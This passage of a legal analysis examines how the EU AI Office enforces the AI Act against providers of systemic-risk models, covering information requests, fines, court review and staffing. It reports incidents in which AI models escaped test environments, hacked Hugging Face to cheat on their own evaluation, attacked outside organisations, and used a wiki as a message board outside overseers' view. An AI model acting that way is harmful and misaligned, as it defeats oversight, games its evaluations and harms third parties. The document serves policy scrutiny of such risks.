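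When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility may be necessary because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that make those models.

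Company A could object to an expert in writing but could not veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the company's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Requiring safeguards or withdrawal

The Commission may ask a provider to take mitigation measures if the Commission's own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Under the Act, this is a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. If its evaluation gave a result of 45 tasks, the Commission could ask Company A for the safeguards that the company had promised at 40.

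Article 93 does not clearly allow the Commission to order a better evaluation. It lets the Commission ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but does not mention Article 55, which covers evaluations. This may be a drafting oversight. The Commission could therefore make Company A complete its records of the test but would have difficulty ordering the company to repeat it. It would have to run its own test, fine the company for breaking Article 55, or persuade the company to offer a better test.

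The AI Act lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The Commission may also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 requires that the step be necessary and appropriate, but does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate the model first. However, a withdrawal based only on a published paper would be hard to defend if the Commission could have tested the model and chose not to. If a company has released its model's weights for download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

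The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of a breach. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. Since Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, a provider could argue that an implementing act cannot create this power. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

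### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €60 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules, mishandled an information request, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. Company A would have a good defence if it had used the best method available at the time and recorded its reasons, but a much weaker one if its engineers had read the academic paper before the tests and ignored it.

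The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes. The provider also gets access to the Commission's file, but usually only outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted documents. This access excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel, so a provider could challenge the evidence against it without learning how officials had debated the choice of test.

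The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including an information request, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### Review by the EU's courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. A company would normally sue in the General Court, the lower of the CJEU's two courts, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

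The courts have the most freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. If the Commission orders a provider to add safeguards or withdraw a model, the courts can annul the order but cannot replace it with their own. Judges would probably focus on the Commission's procedure, as in the customs case about the electron microscope, so the Commission could lose even if its test was better than Company A's.

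A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, although the company can ask the court to suspend it. The court may not give its final judgment until years later, when the model is obsolete, but that judgment could still determine what Article 55 requires of future models.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

Before its powers applied, the Office had to negotiate for access to models. Sharecast News (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage. Later that month, officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

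Two incidents during testing then made the question of access more urgent. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters).

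The Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

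Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The Office called its letter a "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Euractiv describes a similar approach here, with the Commission sending a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction and seems to allow a fine if a company ignores the first request.

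Virkkunen said some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

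The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor the newest models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it could do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can open proceedings without having evaluated either company's models.

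### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the incidents, because both happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

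Once a company has put a model on the EU market, the Commission can probably examine the evaluation behind the release, even if the company did all the work earlier. A very broad reading of the exemption seems less plausible, because providers do much of their testing before release and the Commission could then hardly enforce the duty to evaluate. The Commission would find it harder to act on an accident with a model that the company never released.

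Unlike Company A's case, the incidents mainly concern whether the companies contained their models safely during tests, not whether the tests measured the models' abilities well. The Commission could win both cases without settling which evaluation methods are good enough.

### Who can alert the Office

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three reporting channels. One, the Whistleblower Tool, lets people who work with a provider report possible violations securely. Another lets companies that build on a general-purpose model report its provider. If such a company's complaint leads to proceedings, the company that complained may comment before the Commission closes them.

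The general Complaint Tool covers AI systems, but not the providers of the underlying models. An academic who thinks Company A tested its model badly can still write to the Office or try to interest the Scientific Panel, but has no dedicated channel for a formal complaint. A whistleblower may be more useful to the Office, since an employee can reveal a result the company left out of its report.

The Act makes this distinction between models and systems throughout. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes enforcement as shared between member states and the Commission. The Omnibus gave the Commission new powers over certain AI systems, in Articles 75a to 75c. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform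 or search engine. The Office could therefore investigate a chatbot under Articles 75a to 75c and its underlying model under Articles 91 to 93. Only the investigation of the model would concern the evaluation that Article 55 requires.

### Can 36 people check the industry's work?

The unit responsible for evaluations reportedly had 36 staff in July 2026. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025, so the unit has roughly one person for each model in that count, and it also has other work. It can test only a few models thoroughly. For the rest, the provider's own evaluation will normally stand because nobody has time to repeat it.

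The most common criticism of the system is that its most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this argument in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results itself. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

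Critics got another example when OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The MEP Brando Benifei had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

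The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading reply, so it can argue that it does not have to accept whatever providers report. It can also argue that one surprise test may make every other provider more careful. Financial regulators also rely heavily on what banks report and check only some of it. But this deterrence works only if providers believe an inspection is likely, and there is no sign that the AI Office has carried out one under Article 92.

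Outside help could make inspections more likely. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical support for evaluating models, including for the Code's four specified risks, though there is no public record of which tests contractors have run. The Commission can also draw on the Scientific Panel's 60 members. The Office has named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, a role that includes model testing and evaluation.

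Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Nothing indicates that these tests were evaluations under Article 92, but they give the EU another source of expertise on cyber risks. If the Office relies heavily on partners like ENISA, those partners will in practice choose many of the tests, although the Commission remains legally responsible for any decision based on the results.

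The Omnibus requires that the Office be given adequate resources but doesn't say how many staff that means, and an outside company could hardly use this requirement to force the Commission to hire more testers.

Even so, the Office has stronger powers than most of its counterparts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier. Only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings, whereas the AI Office can respond to a worrying result with an order or a fine.

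### Do companies know what to expect?

Companies complain of the opposite, that the Office has too much discretion. Company A must choose its method before release, but may learn only months later that the Office considers it inadequate. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation specifies how much worse a provider's test must be than the best available one before the Commission will act. The possible penalties are also severe. In September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

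The procedure gives providers some protection, because the Commission must give reasons and prove at least negligence before it imposes a fine. Signatories of the Code can also discuss their methods with the Office before a dispute begins, while companies that have rejected it face more uncertainty.

Private dialogue between the Commission and one company gives others little guidance. If Company A promised to use the academic team's method in future, the Commission could make any related safeguards binding and close the case without deciding whether the original evaluation broke the law. That would be quicker than years in court, and possibly safer for the public, but Company B would not know whether its method was good enough.
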